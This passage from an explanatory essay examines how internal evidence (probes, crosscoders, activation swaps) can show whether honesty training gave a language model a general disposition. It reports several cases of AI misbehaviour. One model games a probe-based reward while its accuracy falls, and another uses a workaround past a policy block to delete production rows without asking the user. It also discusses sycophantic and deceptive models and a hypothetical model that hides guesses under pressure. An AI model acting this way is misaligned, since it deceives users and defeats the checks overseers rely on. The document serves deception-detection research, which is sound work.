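*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, offers another way to separate the effects of the data from those of the training. The researchers start with a dictionary for the original model and fine-tune it, introducing the new data and the new model in separate stages (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Fine-tuning the model probably introduced the features that appear only when the new data and the new model are both present.

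The developers should select candidate features using only coding texts, then test them on medicine. If they instead searched 5,000 features for any that separated medical guesses from solid answers, and each had a 1% chance of doing so by luck, they would expect about 50 false positives. The table shows how they might interpret a feature that changed.

| When the feature is active | Same change in the control? | What it suggests |
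|---|---|---|
| Failed tests and medical guesses, but not successes or solid answers | No | A change that code and medicine share |
| Only failed tests, or only uncertain medical answers | No | A local habit |
| Nearly all answers, including solid ones | No | More hedging or a different tone |
| Questions worded like a benchmark | No | Better recognition of tests |
| Most texts about code | Yes | The training topic |

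The pattern in the first row could still mislead the developers, because a feature that represents the words "I'm not sure" just before the model writes them would also be active in both domains. To check this, they could tell the original model to write "I'm not sure" in reply to a question it can answer. If the feature becomes active, it probably represents the coming words rather than doubt about the answer.

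The developers would also need crosscoders at several layers, since the middle layer that most of these studies used would not show a changed readout. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that features may reflect superficial differences in representation instead of differences in how the models process information. Even at the right layer, then, a feature that is active in both domains is only a candidate for the shared mechanism.

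## Whether held-out honesty gains depend on the internal change

Suppose model diffing finds a feature that is active both when tests fail and when the model guesses at a medical answer. Honesty training strengthened this feature, and the model now admits more of its medical guesses. But training also made other changes, possibly including changes in tone or formatting, so a single training run can't show that the medical gain depended on this feature.

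### Comparing many training runs

The developers could train many copies of the model and check whether the copies with the largest internal change also have the largest held-out gain. They might use five doses of honesty training, from 100 examples to 5,000, and four random seeds at each dose. A seed fixes the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices, so copies with the same dose differ only by chance. For each of the 20 copies, they would record the internal change and the gains on coding and medicine.

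The coding gain matters because a larger dose tends to increase everything at once. Suppose that across the copies, the internal change has a correlation of 0.80 with the medical gain, and that each of these has a correlation of 0.85 with the coding gain. The partial correlation, which removes what the coding gain can predict, is

$$r_{gm\cdot t} = \frac{r_{gm} - r_{gt}\,r_{mt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gt}^2)(1-r_{mt}^2)}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.85^2}{1-0.85^2} = 0.28,$$

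where m is the internal change, g the medical gain and t the coding gain. Most of the impressive correlation came from the fact that some copies simply learned more. What remains is the useful part, since it compares copies that learned coding honesty equally well but changed internally by different amounts.

A low partial correlation isn't conclusive either. If the developers' measurement of the internal change is very noisy, the coding gain may track the true change better than their measurement does. Controlling for the coding gain would then lower the partial correlation even if the held-out honesty gains depend on the internal change.

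The number of runs matters a great deal. To find a 95% interval for a correlation r from n runs, researchers usually convert it to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert back. A correlation of 0.8 from 5 runs has an interval of about −0.28 to 0.99, so it is compatible with no relationship at all. With 20 runs the interval is 0.55 to 0.92. The partial correlation of 0.28 has an interval of about −0.20 to 0.65 even with 20 runs (each variable held constant costs one more run in the formula), so the developers would need many more than 20 to learn much from it.

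Searching through many internal measures makes this problem worse, as it does with crosscoder features. A model with 32 layers and ten candidate directions per layer has 320 measures of internal change. Even if none were related to the medical gain, the largest correlation with it among 320 independent measures would typically be about 0.6 with 20 runs and above 0.95 with 5. Neighbouring layers give similar readings, so the largest chance correlation would be somewhat lower in practice, but a correlation of 0.95 found by a thorough search over five runs is still very weak evidence of a real relationship.

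The developers could choose the layer and direction using half of the runs and test them on the other half. Alternatively, they could shuffle the medical gains among the runs, find the largest of the 320 correlations, and repeat this thousands of times. They would then trust their original best correlation only if it exceeded nearly all of the largest correlations from the shuffles.

### A sycophancy repair with two internal results

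Nobody appears to have published this design for honesty training. The closest work is a series of blog posts by a single author, who deliberately made Qwen3-8B sycophantic, repaired it with several kinds of training, and probed the resulting models. The sixth post, *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, compares five versions of the model.

The sycophantic version was trained on flattering replies to users who stated wrong answers to factual questions. For the most successful repair, a larger, 72-billion-parameter model rewrote the sycophantic model's replies to follow seven written principles, such as not changing an answer merely because the user disagrees. Preference training then favoured the rewrites over the originals. Another version was trained only to imitate the rewrites, and a third by reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model scoring its answers.

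The blogger fitted probes at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's reply would be sycophantic. The frozen probe comes from the sycophantic version.

| Version | Sycophancy | Refitted probe, AUROC at best layer | Frozen probe, mean AUROC over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 0.789 | 0.661 |
| Made sycophantic | 0.447 | 0.853 | (source of the probe) |
| Imitation of rewrites | 0.348 | 0.845 | 0.738 |
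| Preference training | 0.166 | 0.877 | 0.701 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.169 | 0.731 | 0.651 |

The two best repairs behaved about equally well, and the blogger regards the difference between them as noise, but the repaired models look rather different internally. Preference training left the model with the sharpest distinction between sycophantic and honest replies. After reinforcement learning, the old probe worked no better than it did on the original model. Probes fitted on shuffled labels scored 0.523 on average. The blogger concludes that preference training kept the distinction and taught the model to choose the honest side, whereas reinforcement learning changed the representation more deeply.

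The first part of this conclusion rests on the small difference between AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.853. If about 30% of the 500 replies were sycophantic, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the gap could easily be chance. The two figures also come from different layers, layer 3 in the sycophantic version and layer 35, the last, in the repaired one. At the last layer the model is about to choose its first word, and its sycophantic replies often open with "You're absolutely right!" or "Absolutely", so the probe may partly be detecting those opening words. The labels also differ, because each version is sycophantic on different prompts.

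The measurements for reinforcement learning were unstable. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* describes an earlier probing run in which only 7 of the 36 layers in the reinforcement-learning version had a signal above chance, compared with 32 in the later run. In the same post, a preference method called IPO had the highest AUROC for a refitted probe (0.931) but a mediocre sycophancy score (0.281), so a sharp internal distinction evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

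The earlier post gives enough figures for a small version of the correlation design. Across its four repair methods, the frozen probe's AUROC has a correlation of −0.14 with sycophancy (95% interval −0.97 to 0.95). Four repairs are too few to show whether deeper internal change goes with better behaviour.

The behavioural test was only partly held out. According to the first post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, some of its factual questions also occur in the training data. The blogger tracked seen and unseen questions separately but doesn't give separate results. The sycophancy score averages three rates: how often the model agrees with a wrong suggestion, how often it drops a correct answer when challenged, and how often its opinion of a poem, argument or mathematical solution shifts toward the user's. The opinion tasks are the closest to a new domain, since the training prompts were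 apparently all factual. On these tasks, the rate fell from about 0.20 in the sycophantic version to 0.061 with preference training and 0.113 with reinforcement learning, compared with 0.115 in the original model.

That looks like a real held-out gain, at least for preference training. But the study ran its probes only on factual prompts, so it has no internal measurement from the held-out domain.

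*Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, the fifth post, notes that the preferred answers were about 10% longer than the rejected ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model that wrote them also judged the results. If that model favors longer answers or its own style, the score of 0.166 makes the training look more effective than it was. The version trained by reinforcement learning answered only 53% of plain factual questions correctly, compared with 62% for the original, and hedged on 18%.

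The first post includes one test that goes beyond reading activations. After an ordinary round of preference training had brought sycophancy almost back to its original level, the blogger trained both the repaired model and the original on sycophantic replies. The repaired model was more sycophantic after 5 updates than the original was after 50. Something from the earlier sycophantic training had clearly survived in the weights, but the test doesn't show that it was the direction the probe had found. The blogger says that the study has no causal test and that the next step would be to copy activations between models.

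### Training on the internal quantity itself

Another approach is to train a model on an internal measurement and test whether it becomes more honest. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained on the similarity between a model's activations for itself and for someone else. The idea came from empathy research, which found that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's.

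Their method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in who is involved. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The training adjusts LoRA matrices to reduce

$$L = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}}\rVert^2,$$

where the A's are the outputs of one layer's attention block (the part that moves information between token positions) and d is the number of entries. No training example contains an honest answer.

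In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. An answer that points him to the cheap object instead counts as deceptive. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each of three models with five seeds and tested each copy on 250 versions of the story. They also tried two new stories, including a treasure hunt in which nearly every answer was deceptive before training. The last column gives the average squared difference between the "self" and "other" activations in the model's feed-forward blocks, one of the two main parts of each layer.

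| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive after | Treasure hunt, after | Self-other difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 0.527 → 0.527 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.593 → 0.315 |

A prompt that asked the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. The two larger models' results are striking because the training never rewarded an honest answer. Mistral's failure on the treasure hunt shows that the effect doesn't always generalize. The abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website gives different figures for Mistral, 95.2% before training and 15.9% after, so the starting rate seems to depend heavily on the setup.

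The training was designed to reduce the self-other difference, so a smaller difference shows that the training worked as intended but doesn't establish that honesty depends on the reduction. In Gemma, the difference in the feed-forward blocks didn't change, although deception nearly disappeared. Only after finding this did Carauleanu and colleagues look at the attention blocks, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. Some fall there was to be expected, because the loss acted directly on an attention block.

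The training could also have taught the model something simpler than honesty, which is to name the room with the expensive object whoever is asking. That room is the sensible choice when the model suggests a room to itself, and making its internal representations of prompts about Bob match those of prompts about itself may teach it to give Bob the same answer. Another test counts against the crudest version of this explanation. When Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, the trained models still said correctly where Bob would think it was in 95% to 100% of cases. A better test would use a story in which naming the expensive object's room is the lie.

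The researchers also measured overlap in a setting where it wasn't a training target. They trained two small agents in a simple game, rewarding only one of them for misleading another agent. The honest agent had more self-other overlap, and with enough episodes the researchers could use overlap to tell the two apart every time, across as many as 1,500 random seeds. However, the seeds appear to be repeated plays by the same two trained agents, so any correlation between overlap and honesty would have a sample size of two.

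Training a model on an internal measurement can even make the measurement stop indicating what it used to. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) fitted a probe that predicted whether a small Qwen model had solved an arithmetic puzzle, with an AUROC of about 0.98. They then rewarded the model for a high probe score instead of a correct answer. Over 100 updates the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. The probe had apparently relied on the style in which the model wrote correct solutions, and the model learned to exploit this.

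If honesty training uses an internal measurement in its loss or reward, the developers need a different measurement to explain the result, preferably one they chose before training and did not use during it.

### Inserting and resetting a component

A causal test changes one part of the model and leaves the rest alone. The developers have both the original model and the trained one, so they can swap a component in either direction. In an insertion test, they put the trained version of the component into the original model. In a reset test, they put the original version into the trained model.

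The component can be a set of weights. This is easy with LoRA, because the changes to each layer are separate matrices, and the developers can load those for layer 20 alone or leave out only those. It can also be part of an activation, such as the part along an honesty direction or a crosscoder feature. If a₀ and a₁ are the two models' activations on the same text and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the two tests use

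$$a_{\text{insert}} = a_0 + \big((a_1-a_0)\cdot v\big)v, \qquad a_{\text{reset}} = a_1 - \big((a_1-a_0)\cdot v\big)v.$$

With a₀ = (1, 2), a₁ = (4, 3) and v = (1, 0), the inserted activation is (4, 2) and the reset one is (1, 3). The developers have to run both models on the reply as it grows and repeat the swap at every token. Unlike steering with a fixed vector, the swap moves each activation only as far as training moved it on that text.

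Suppose honest answers on a held-out test rise from 40% to 70% after training. Inserting the trained component into the original model gives 52%, and resetting that component in the trained model gives 61%.

| | Everything else original | Everything else trained |
|---|---|---|
| Component original | 40% | 61% |
| Component trained | 52% | 70% |

The total gain is 30 points. The developers get 12 points, or 40% of the gain, when they add the component by itself, and lose 9 points, or 30% of the gain, when they remove it from the trained model.

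The figures differ because the component's effect depends on the other changes. The other changes alone raise honesty by 21 points, from 40% to 61%. Adding the component's 12 points would give a gain of 33, but the actual gain is 30. Some answers must become honest with either change alone, so adding the two gains counts those answers twice. In the earlier example, by contrast, the changed activation and the changed readout each needed the other to have an effect.

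Part of the gap may come from using percentages, since a rate that is already high has less room to rise. On a log-odds scale the two shares are 39% and 32%, closer but still not equal. The gap could also be due to chance. If the developers used a separate set of 500 questions for each of the four rates, the 3-point discrepancy would have a standard error of about 4 points. Asking all four versions the same questions would usually reduce the standard error.

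The first share describes what the component can do without the rest of the training, and the second describes what the trained model would lose without the component, so neither is the correct one. Averaging them gives 35%, but components that behave very differently could have the same average. Adding one component might produce 70% of the gain while removing it loses none, and another might show the reverse.

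The insertion test can also understate how much the trained model relies on a representation. This happens if honesty training created a new representation that the original model's later layers can't use, as general post-training seems to have done in the models that Du and colleagues studied. In that case, the reset test is the better guide.

### Controls for a swap

As with steering, the developers should repeat the insertion with changes unrelated to honesty. If a random change of the same size raises honesty from 40% to 46%, half of the component's 12-point gain is not specific to what training taught.

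A fair control moves the activation along a random direction by as much as the real swap did. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the shift that training caused typically has a component along a random direction that is only about one sixty-fourth of its full length. Copying just that component would hardly alter the activation, so almost any honesty direction would have a larger effect. The developers could get a better control by inserting the same component from the copy with neutral fine-tuning, because that change is just as natural as the real swap.

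The developers also have to run the tests on the domain they want to explain, because a component might produce 40% of the gain on coding and none on medicine. As with crosscoder features, they should choose the component using only coding prompts, then measure the effects of inserting and resetting it on medical questions. They should also check that inserting it doesn't just make the model hedge on medical questions it can answer.

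### Redundant pathways

Resetting a component can have no effect even when that component contributes to the honesty gain. Suppose training gave the model two pathways through which its internal uncertainty affects its answers, and either is enough to produce "I'm not sure". Resetting either one alone would leave the model just as honest, so the developers might conclude that neither contributed. Resetting both would remove the whole gain. The developers can't easily test every combination, because even 32 layers make 496 pairs, but they can reset components in groups and then divide up any group that has an effect.

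The sycophancy study suggests that the information, at least, is often redundant. The blogger took the best probe direction for each version of the model, removed it from the recorded activations and fitted a new probe. In four of the five versions, the new probe's AUROC was 92% to 102% of the old one's. In the preference-trained version, AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.713, which is 81% of the old value, and the blogger infers that this version relies unusually heavily on one direction.

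These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, since a useless probe would still score 0.5. Measured from 0.5, preference training kept only 56% of the signal, reinforcement learning kept 75%, and the other three versions kept 94% or more. The blogger tested only what a probe can read and didn't remove the direction while the model was running, so the direction's effect on the answers is unknown.

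Different positions can also carry the same information. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, swapped activations between two versions of a film review that differed in an adjective and a verb. Copying the activations for either word alone, at an early layer, moved the model's verdict about half as far as copying the whole layer, because later layers could still draw on the other word. Several positions in a medical question might likewise carry the information that the answer is uncertain.

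### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Researchers often don't know which direction to swap, so they train one, adjusting it until copying the activation along it produces the desired answer as strongly as possible. The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search. Oddly, copying only the part of an activation it learns often changes the output more than copying the whole activation.

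Tanyel and Ayvaz report that the method's typical score on one benchmark was two to three times that of copying the whole activation. In their film review example, a single learned direction at the last layer moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did.

Copying part of an activation can change the answer's score more than copying all of it. For small changes, a swap changes the score by w · Δ, where w is the readout and Δ is the change in the activation. If w = (1, 1) and Δ = (3, −1), copying everything changes the score by 3 − 1 = 2. Copying only the first coordinate changes it by 3, because this leaves out the second coordinate, which lowers the score by 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, in this approximation, a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest changes the score in the opposite direction. Training a direction to have the largest possible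 effect will select such parts.

Training the direction instead to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess, which had come mainly from the training objective rather than the model. With the original objective, the method also found effects at places in the network where copying the whole activation had no clear effect.

This matters for the 40% in the example. If the developers trained their direction to make the original model as honest as possible, part of the 12-point gain may come from the search for that direction. They should also copy the whole activation at the same layer. If that raises honesty only from 40% to 48%, the learned direction produces 4 points more than the model's actual internal change at that layer.

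### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

In an extreme case, the learned direction can have an effect even when the true effect is zero. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this happens. The learned direction combines two others. One is disconnected, meaning that activations vary along it between inputs but later weights don't use it. The other is dormant, meaning that it would affect later computation but the activations hardly vary along it.

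Suppose a readout ignores the first coordinate of an activation and uses only the second. The original model's activation is (0, 0) and the trained model's is (4, 0), so training changed only the coordinate that the readout ignores. Copying the trained model's whole activation into the original model leaves the score at 0. If the developers instead copy only the part of the change along (1, 1)/√2, the activation becomes (2, 2) and the score rises to 2. They would seem to have found the cause of the model's honesty, but the score rose through a pathway that neither model was using.

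A search for the direction with the strongest effect will find this one. If a direction makes an angle θ with the first axis, its score is 4 cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove that, in general, the best illusory direction gives the disconnected and dormant parts equal weight.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues dispute that a dormant pathway explains one published example. Under either interpretation, the practical defence is to compare every learned direction with a copy of the whole activation.

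Neither model naturally produces the invented activation (2, 2), so the later layers may do things with it that they never do otherwise. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues, which found that interventions can activate hidden pathways by pushing a model into unusual internal states. The risk is greater with swaps along a single direction than with swaps of whole activations, because the result mixes activations from both models. The developers can check how far the mixed activation lies from natural ones, and whether the model still writes normally on unrelated questions.

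### Decodable but not causal

Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic probe is a clear example of how a probe can read information almost perfectly even though the information can't be exploited by steering. Before using the probe as a reward, they added its direction to the activation at the end of the model's written reasoning, at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the average activation length, and let the model continue to its answer. They did the same with random directions. Without steering, the model solved 57.7% of 97 puzzles.

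| Strength | Probe direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% |

The probe direction did no better than the random ones. The random directions moved accuracy by up to 6 points, so the control is necessary. Someone who had tested only the probe direction at strength 1 might have reported a small improvement.

The test would have missed a modest effect, because with 97 puzzles the difference between two of these percentages has a standard error of about 7 points. The same problem affects the report's claim that the direction became causal after the model had trained on the probe's score. After that training, the direction beat the random one by 8.3 points at strength 1, which is less than one and a half standard errors, and did worse than the random one at strength 2. The added vectors were also very long, as in Zolfaghari's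 steering experiment.

The null result may have a simpler explanation. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually settled on an equation, and a stronger internal signal of "this is correct" can't correct the arithmetic. The signal might still affect other behavior, such as whether the model tries again or how confident it sounds, but Yeung and Ramaswamy measured only accuracy.

Developers who train a model for honesty want to know whether its internal signal that it is guessing makes it admit that it is guessing. There is no reason to expect that changing this signal would make the model's medical answers more accurate, so if the developers measured accuracy alone, they could dismiss a direction that controls these admissions.

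## What internal evidence shows about a learned disposition

Suppose the developers have run all these tests on the coding-to-medicine model and the results look good. They now want to conclude that the model has learned a general disposition to be honest. Their argument has five premises:

1. The internal measure tracks something relevant to honesty, such as whether the model is guessing, in both the original and the trained model.
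2. Honesty training changed what the measure tracks, or how the model uses it.
3. Code and medicine share this change.
4. The medical gain depends on it.
5. The change would have the same effect in circumstances that nobody has tested.

If all five premises are true, it's reasonable to say that the model has learned to be honest in general. But if the developers give each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That is the minimum chance that the model is honest in general, because it could still be honest if one premise failed, for instance if separate changes produced the coding and medical gains.

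### What the measure tracks

A probe's reliability depends on its labels, and it is hard to label what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model's beliefs easily change with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a new prompt makes a model say something false, its belief may have changed, or it may be playing a role or trying to mislead someone. They also consider it conceivable that a system well described as having beliefs has no easily accessible internal representation of them.

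*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a further problem with asking the model afterwards. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number a few turns later. If sampling is deterministic until that last answer, the model's internal state before it is the same in every run. The answers can still differ, even though the model can't have chosen a different number beforehand in each run. Similarly, a model that later admits a lie need not have represented its statement as false when it made it.

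The developers can avoid much of this by claiming less. They can check whether a medical answer varies between attempts without deciding what the model believes. They can also read the activations while the model is answering instead of after a follow-up question. The conclusion is then weaker, because a measure of guessing covers only one part of honesty.

### What training changed

The second premise is trivial if any internal change counts, because fine-tuning always causes some. It is informative only if the developers chose the measure before training and the change is larger than in the copy with neutral fine-tuning.

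A more serious worry is that training changed the model's beliefs instead of its honesty. A deception probe is meant to detect a conflict between a model's output and what the model internally represents as true. If the model believes a false statement it makes, there is no conflict to detect. The probe would therefore flag fewer lies whether honesty training made the model more candid or made it believe its own false answers.

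Training can apparently do the second of these, though not easily. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used truth probes to test models that took on historical personas. Prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning on the persona all made the model speak in character but did not change the probes' scores much. Deeper character training began to shift the scores, most clearly in the larger model. Cooney similarly warns that a model may not fully adopt an implausible belief that a researcher tries to give it. Honesty training may be riskier in this respect if it resembles character training.

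Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case that shows how hard it can be to tell a lie from a mistake. When a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a production table, the model used a workaround without asking the user. A tool that translates activations into short descriptions suggested that, just before acting, the model wrongly believed the user had already approved. If that reading is right, a claim by the model that it had permission would have been false but sincere.

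To check whether training made the model more honest or gave it false beliefs, the developers could ask neutral factual questions alongside the deception probe. If the probe flags fewer lies and the neutral answers are as accurate as before, greater honesty is the better explanation. If accuracy has fallen on the same subjects, the model may have come to believe its former lies.

### A shared change and the medical gain

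A change found in both code and medicine might affect only cautious phrases such as "I'm not sure". *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests a stricter test, although it addresses a different question. The researchers studied whether a model's descriptions of how it does a task come from the process that does the task. They isolated the mechanisms behind the task and the descriptions, then compared them. They report several lines of evidence that faithful descriptions share a localized proximal cause with the learned knowledge they describe, meaning that both depend on a nearby stage of the computation.

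The developers could do the same for the model's admissions about coding and about medicine, locating the cause of each separately instead of searching for one component that fits both. They would also have to show that any component common to both distinguishes guesses from well-supported answers before the model begins its reply, to rule out a mere tendency to use cautious phrases.

Next, they have to run the insertion and reset tests to show that the medical gain depends on this component. Even a clear result could mislead them, because the component might control pessimism rather than honesty. Shkolnikov's treatment of a well-known experiment offers a way to check. In the experiment, a model trades shares on inside information and then reports to its manager. The model can falsely deny a trade it made or falsely admit to one it didn't make, but only the denial protects its gains. If the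 model favours falsehoods mainly when they bring an advantage, that is evidence that the advantage contributes to its preference.

The coding model can make a similar pair of errors: reporting success after a failed test, or failure after a passed one. If training cuts false reports of success from 70% to 15% and leaves false reports of failure at 2%, the model seems to have become more honest, and the reset should bring back the false reports of success in particular. If false reports of failure instead rose to 40%, the model would mostly have become more likely to report failure whatever the test result.

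The developers could also change what the user knows. In experiments with two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that what the recipient knew could causally affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. An honest coding model should report the failure whether or not the user can rerun the tests.

### Circumstances that nobody tested

The last premise is different, because no measurement on the tested inputs can settle it, however detailed the measurement is. Suppose the model's score for admitting a guess is

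$$s = w\cdot h - 10\,\max(0,\; t-5),$$

where h is the activation, w is the readout and t is a number inside the model that rises with, say, the pressure to please an important client. If t is between 0 and 4 on every tested prompt, the second term is always zero. Compare this model with another that lacks the term altogether. On the tested prompts the two have the same activations and give the same answers, so every probe gives the same result. Insertion and reset tests also agree, as long as they don't push t above 5. But on a prompt with t = 7, the first model's score drops by 20, and it conceals its guess.

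More tests help only if one of them raises t far enough. The example is artificial, but the model trained to react to a deployment tag could also look ordinary on every prompt without the tag.

One partial reply is that the weights are the same for every input, so an analyst who understood them completely would see the extra term. Nobody can do this for a model with billions of weights. Another is that researchers can create internal states that their prompts don't produce, for instance by setting t to 7 directly, but they first have to suspect that t matters. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Opus 4.7 when it used steering to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested. The model became more deceptive, though Anthropic considered the effect modest.

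The third reply is ordinary induction, and it is probably the best. Training on coding admissions would not obviously teach a model to make an exception for important clients. If the same mechanism has worked in code, medicine and law, with and without pressure, it is sensible to expect it to work for tax advice too. But earlier training may have rewarded pleasing important clients, so the developers have less reason to be confident in cases involving them. Their confidence should therefore depend on the circumstance rather than be the same for all untested situations.

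Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws a related distinction in its argument about dangerous behaviour. It calls unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour very unlikely, but for unknown misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

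### Learned or uncovered

Even if all five premises hold, the word "learned" may be wrong. The original model might already have been disposed to admit uncertainty, but a habit of reporting success masked this disposition. Training would then have only removed the habit. The model that Shi and colleagues repaired in 60 updates may be an example.

The difference has some practical importance, since a superficial change made in 60 updates might be undone just as fast. The developers could fine-tune the honest model on a few dishonest replies and see how soon it relapses, as the sycophancy blogger did. If it takes longer to relapse than other equally honest models, the change is probably deeper.

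### When the developers find no change

If the probes and crosscoders instead show no difference between the two models, even though the medical admissions still rose from 20% to 55%, the result could have several explanations.

The measure may find no change because it is too insensitive to detect one. The developers can test this by making a change of known size to the model and checking whether the measure detects it. If it misses a change as large as the one they expected from honesty training, then finding no change in the real model is very weak evidence that none occurred.

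Training may also have changed only the readout, so the developers should check whether the model's admissions now depend more strongly on the probe's score.

The disposition may instead have its basis in several places, each too small to detect. That would count against a single shared mechanism but not against a general disposition. On some philosophical views, though, the internal states matter for their own sake. *AI Wellbeing* notes that, on some accounts, the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to produce other mental states as well as dispositions to behave. If honesty is like this, a model could give honest answers in every situation and still lack part of what honesty requires.

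Losing evidence for the disposition is different from gaining evidence against it. If the developers find a shared change and later discover that their fitting and test data overlapped, they have lost their evidence, but they have not learned that the model is dishonest. By contrast, if the model admits 55% of its guesses when the questions look like a benchmark and only 20% when a patient asks the same things in ordinary words, that is evidence against a general disposition, even if nobody has ever probed the model.

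### A worked example with invented probabilities

Bayes' rule makes the difference easier to see. Suppose the developers start with even odds between two hypotheses, that the model has a general disposition to be honest (G) and that it has only local habits (L). They think the internal tests would find a shared change with probability 0.6 under G and 0.3 under L. If the tests find one, then

$$P(G\mid \text{found}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.3} = 0.67.$$

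If the tests find nothing, the corresponding probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, and the result is 0.4/1.1, or 36%. If the developers find a change and then learn that overlapping data spoiled the test, they go back from 67% to 50%, not to 36%.

These figures assume that the probe is always right about whether there is a shared change. Suppose it is wrong 20% of the time. The probability that it indicates a change is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 under G, and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 under L. The table shows how the developers' belief in a general disposition changes.

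| How often the probe is wrong | After it reports a change | After it reports no change |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 67% | 36% |
| 20% of the time | 60% | 42% |
| 40% of the time | 53% | 47% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

Some errors pull only one of the two figures towards 50%. If the probe misses half of the real changes but never reports a false one, a positive report still raises belief to 67%, while a negative report lowers it only to 45%. Many of the tools described earlier may err in this way when the change is small, so the developers should trust negative results less than positive ones.

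The behavioural result about patients could matter far more than any of these. If a drop from 55% to 20% outside benchmarks has a probability of 0.05 under G and 0.4 under L, seeing that drop lowers the probability of G from 50% to 0.05/0.45, or 11%.

Several positive results are weaker evidence together when they are not independent. In the example, each positive result doubles the odds, so five independent ones would turn even odds into 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. Probes at five neighbouring layers are far from independent. A measure that the developers used as a training signal is also no longer independent evidence of what training achieved.

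The 0.6 and the 0.3 are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has a collection of models known to have general honesty or only local habits. Researchers could build approximations. For instance, they could deliberately train separate honest habits into a set of models and count how often the internal tests still find a shared change. Until they do, a precise posterior probability would be rather misleading.

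### Stability under small disturbances

A disposition should be stable, so one way to look for it is to disturb the model slightly and check whether it stays honest. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Think Before You Lie* on open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. They gave each model a dilemma with an honest and a deceptive option, and attached a negative consequence to honesty. In one, a manager credits you with a teammate's analysis, and you can either correct the manager or accept the praise. They then reworded the dilemma, sampled new reasoning, or added random noise to the activations. Each change reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. The researchers conclude that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of the model's activation space than honesty does.

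The resampling result is much less informative than it looks. Before reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice and is honest in 80 of them each time. The number of answers that change from honest to deceptive must equal the number that change from deceptive to honest. If 8 change in each direction, that is 10% of the 80 honest answers and 40% of the 20 deceptive ones. Any model that is honest 80% of the time will show this fourfold difference on average, whatever the shape of its activation space. The same applies to rewording if the original version is no different in kind from the paraphrases.

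Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They took the final activations from two lines of reasoning that led to the same answer, moved gradually from one to the other, and checked whether the probability of that answer stayed above one half. In Gemma 3 12B, it did for all 192 pairs of honest answers but only 161 of the 192 deceptive pairs, which suggests that the deceptive region has gaps. In a small Qwen model, all pairs of both kinds passed. With the most noise added, 172 honest pairs and 164 deceptive ones passed, a difference that could easily be chance.

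In the same study, Gemma 3 27B's written reasoning was a poor guide to whether its recommendation would be honest or deceptive, so reading it cannot replace internal measures. Another model read the reasoning, cut off before the decision, and predicted honest recommendations with about 97% accuracy but deceptive ones with only 53%, close to chance.

Yuan and colleagues studied only models that had already had post-training, and they ask whether training is what makes deception fragile. Testing a model before and after honesty training would help answer this, but the developers would have to allow for the change in the overall rate. If p is the share of honest answers and f is the share of those that flip on a second attempt, a suitable measure is

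$$\kappa = 1-\frac{f}{1-p}.$$

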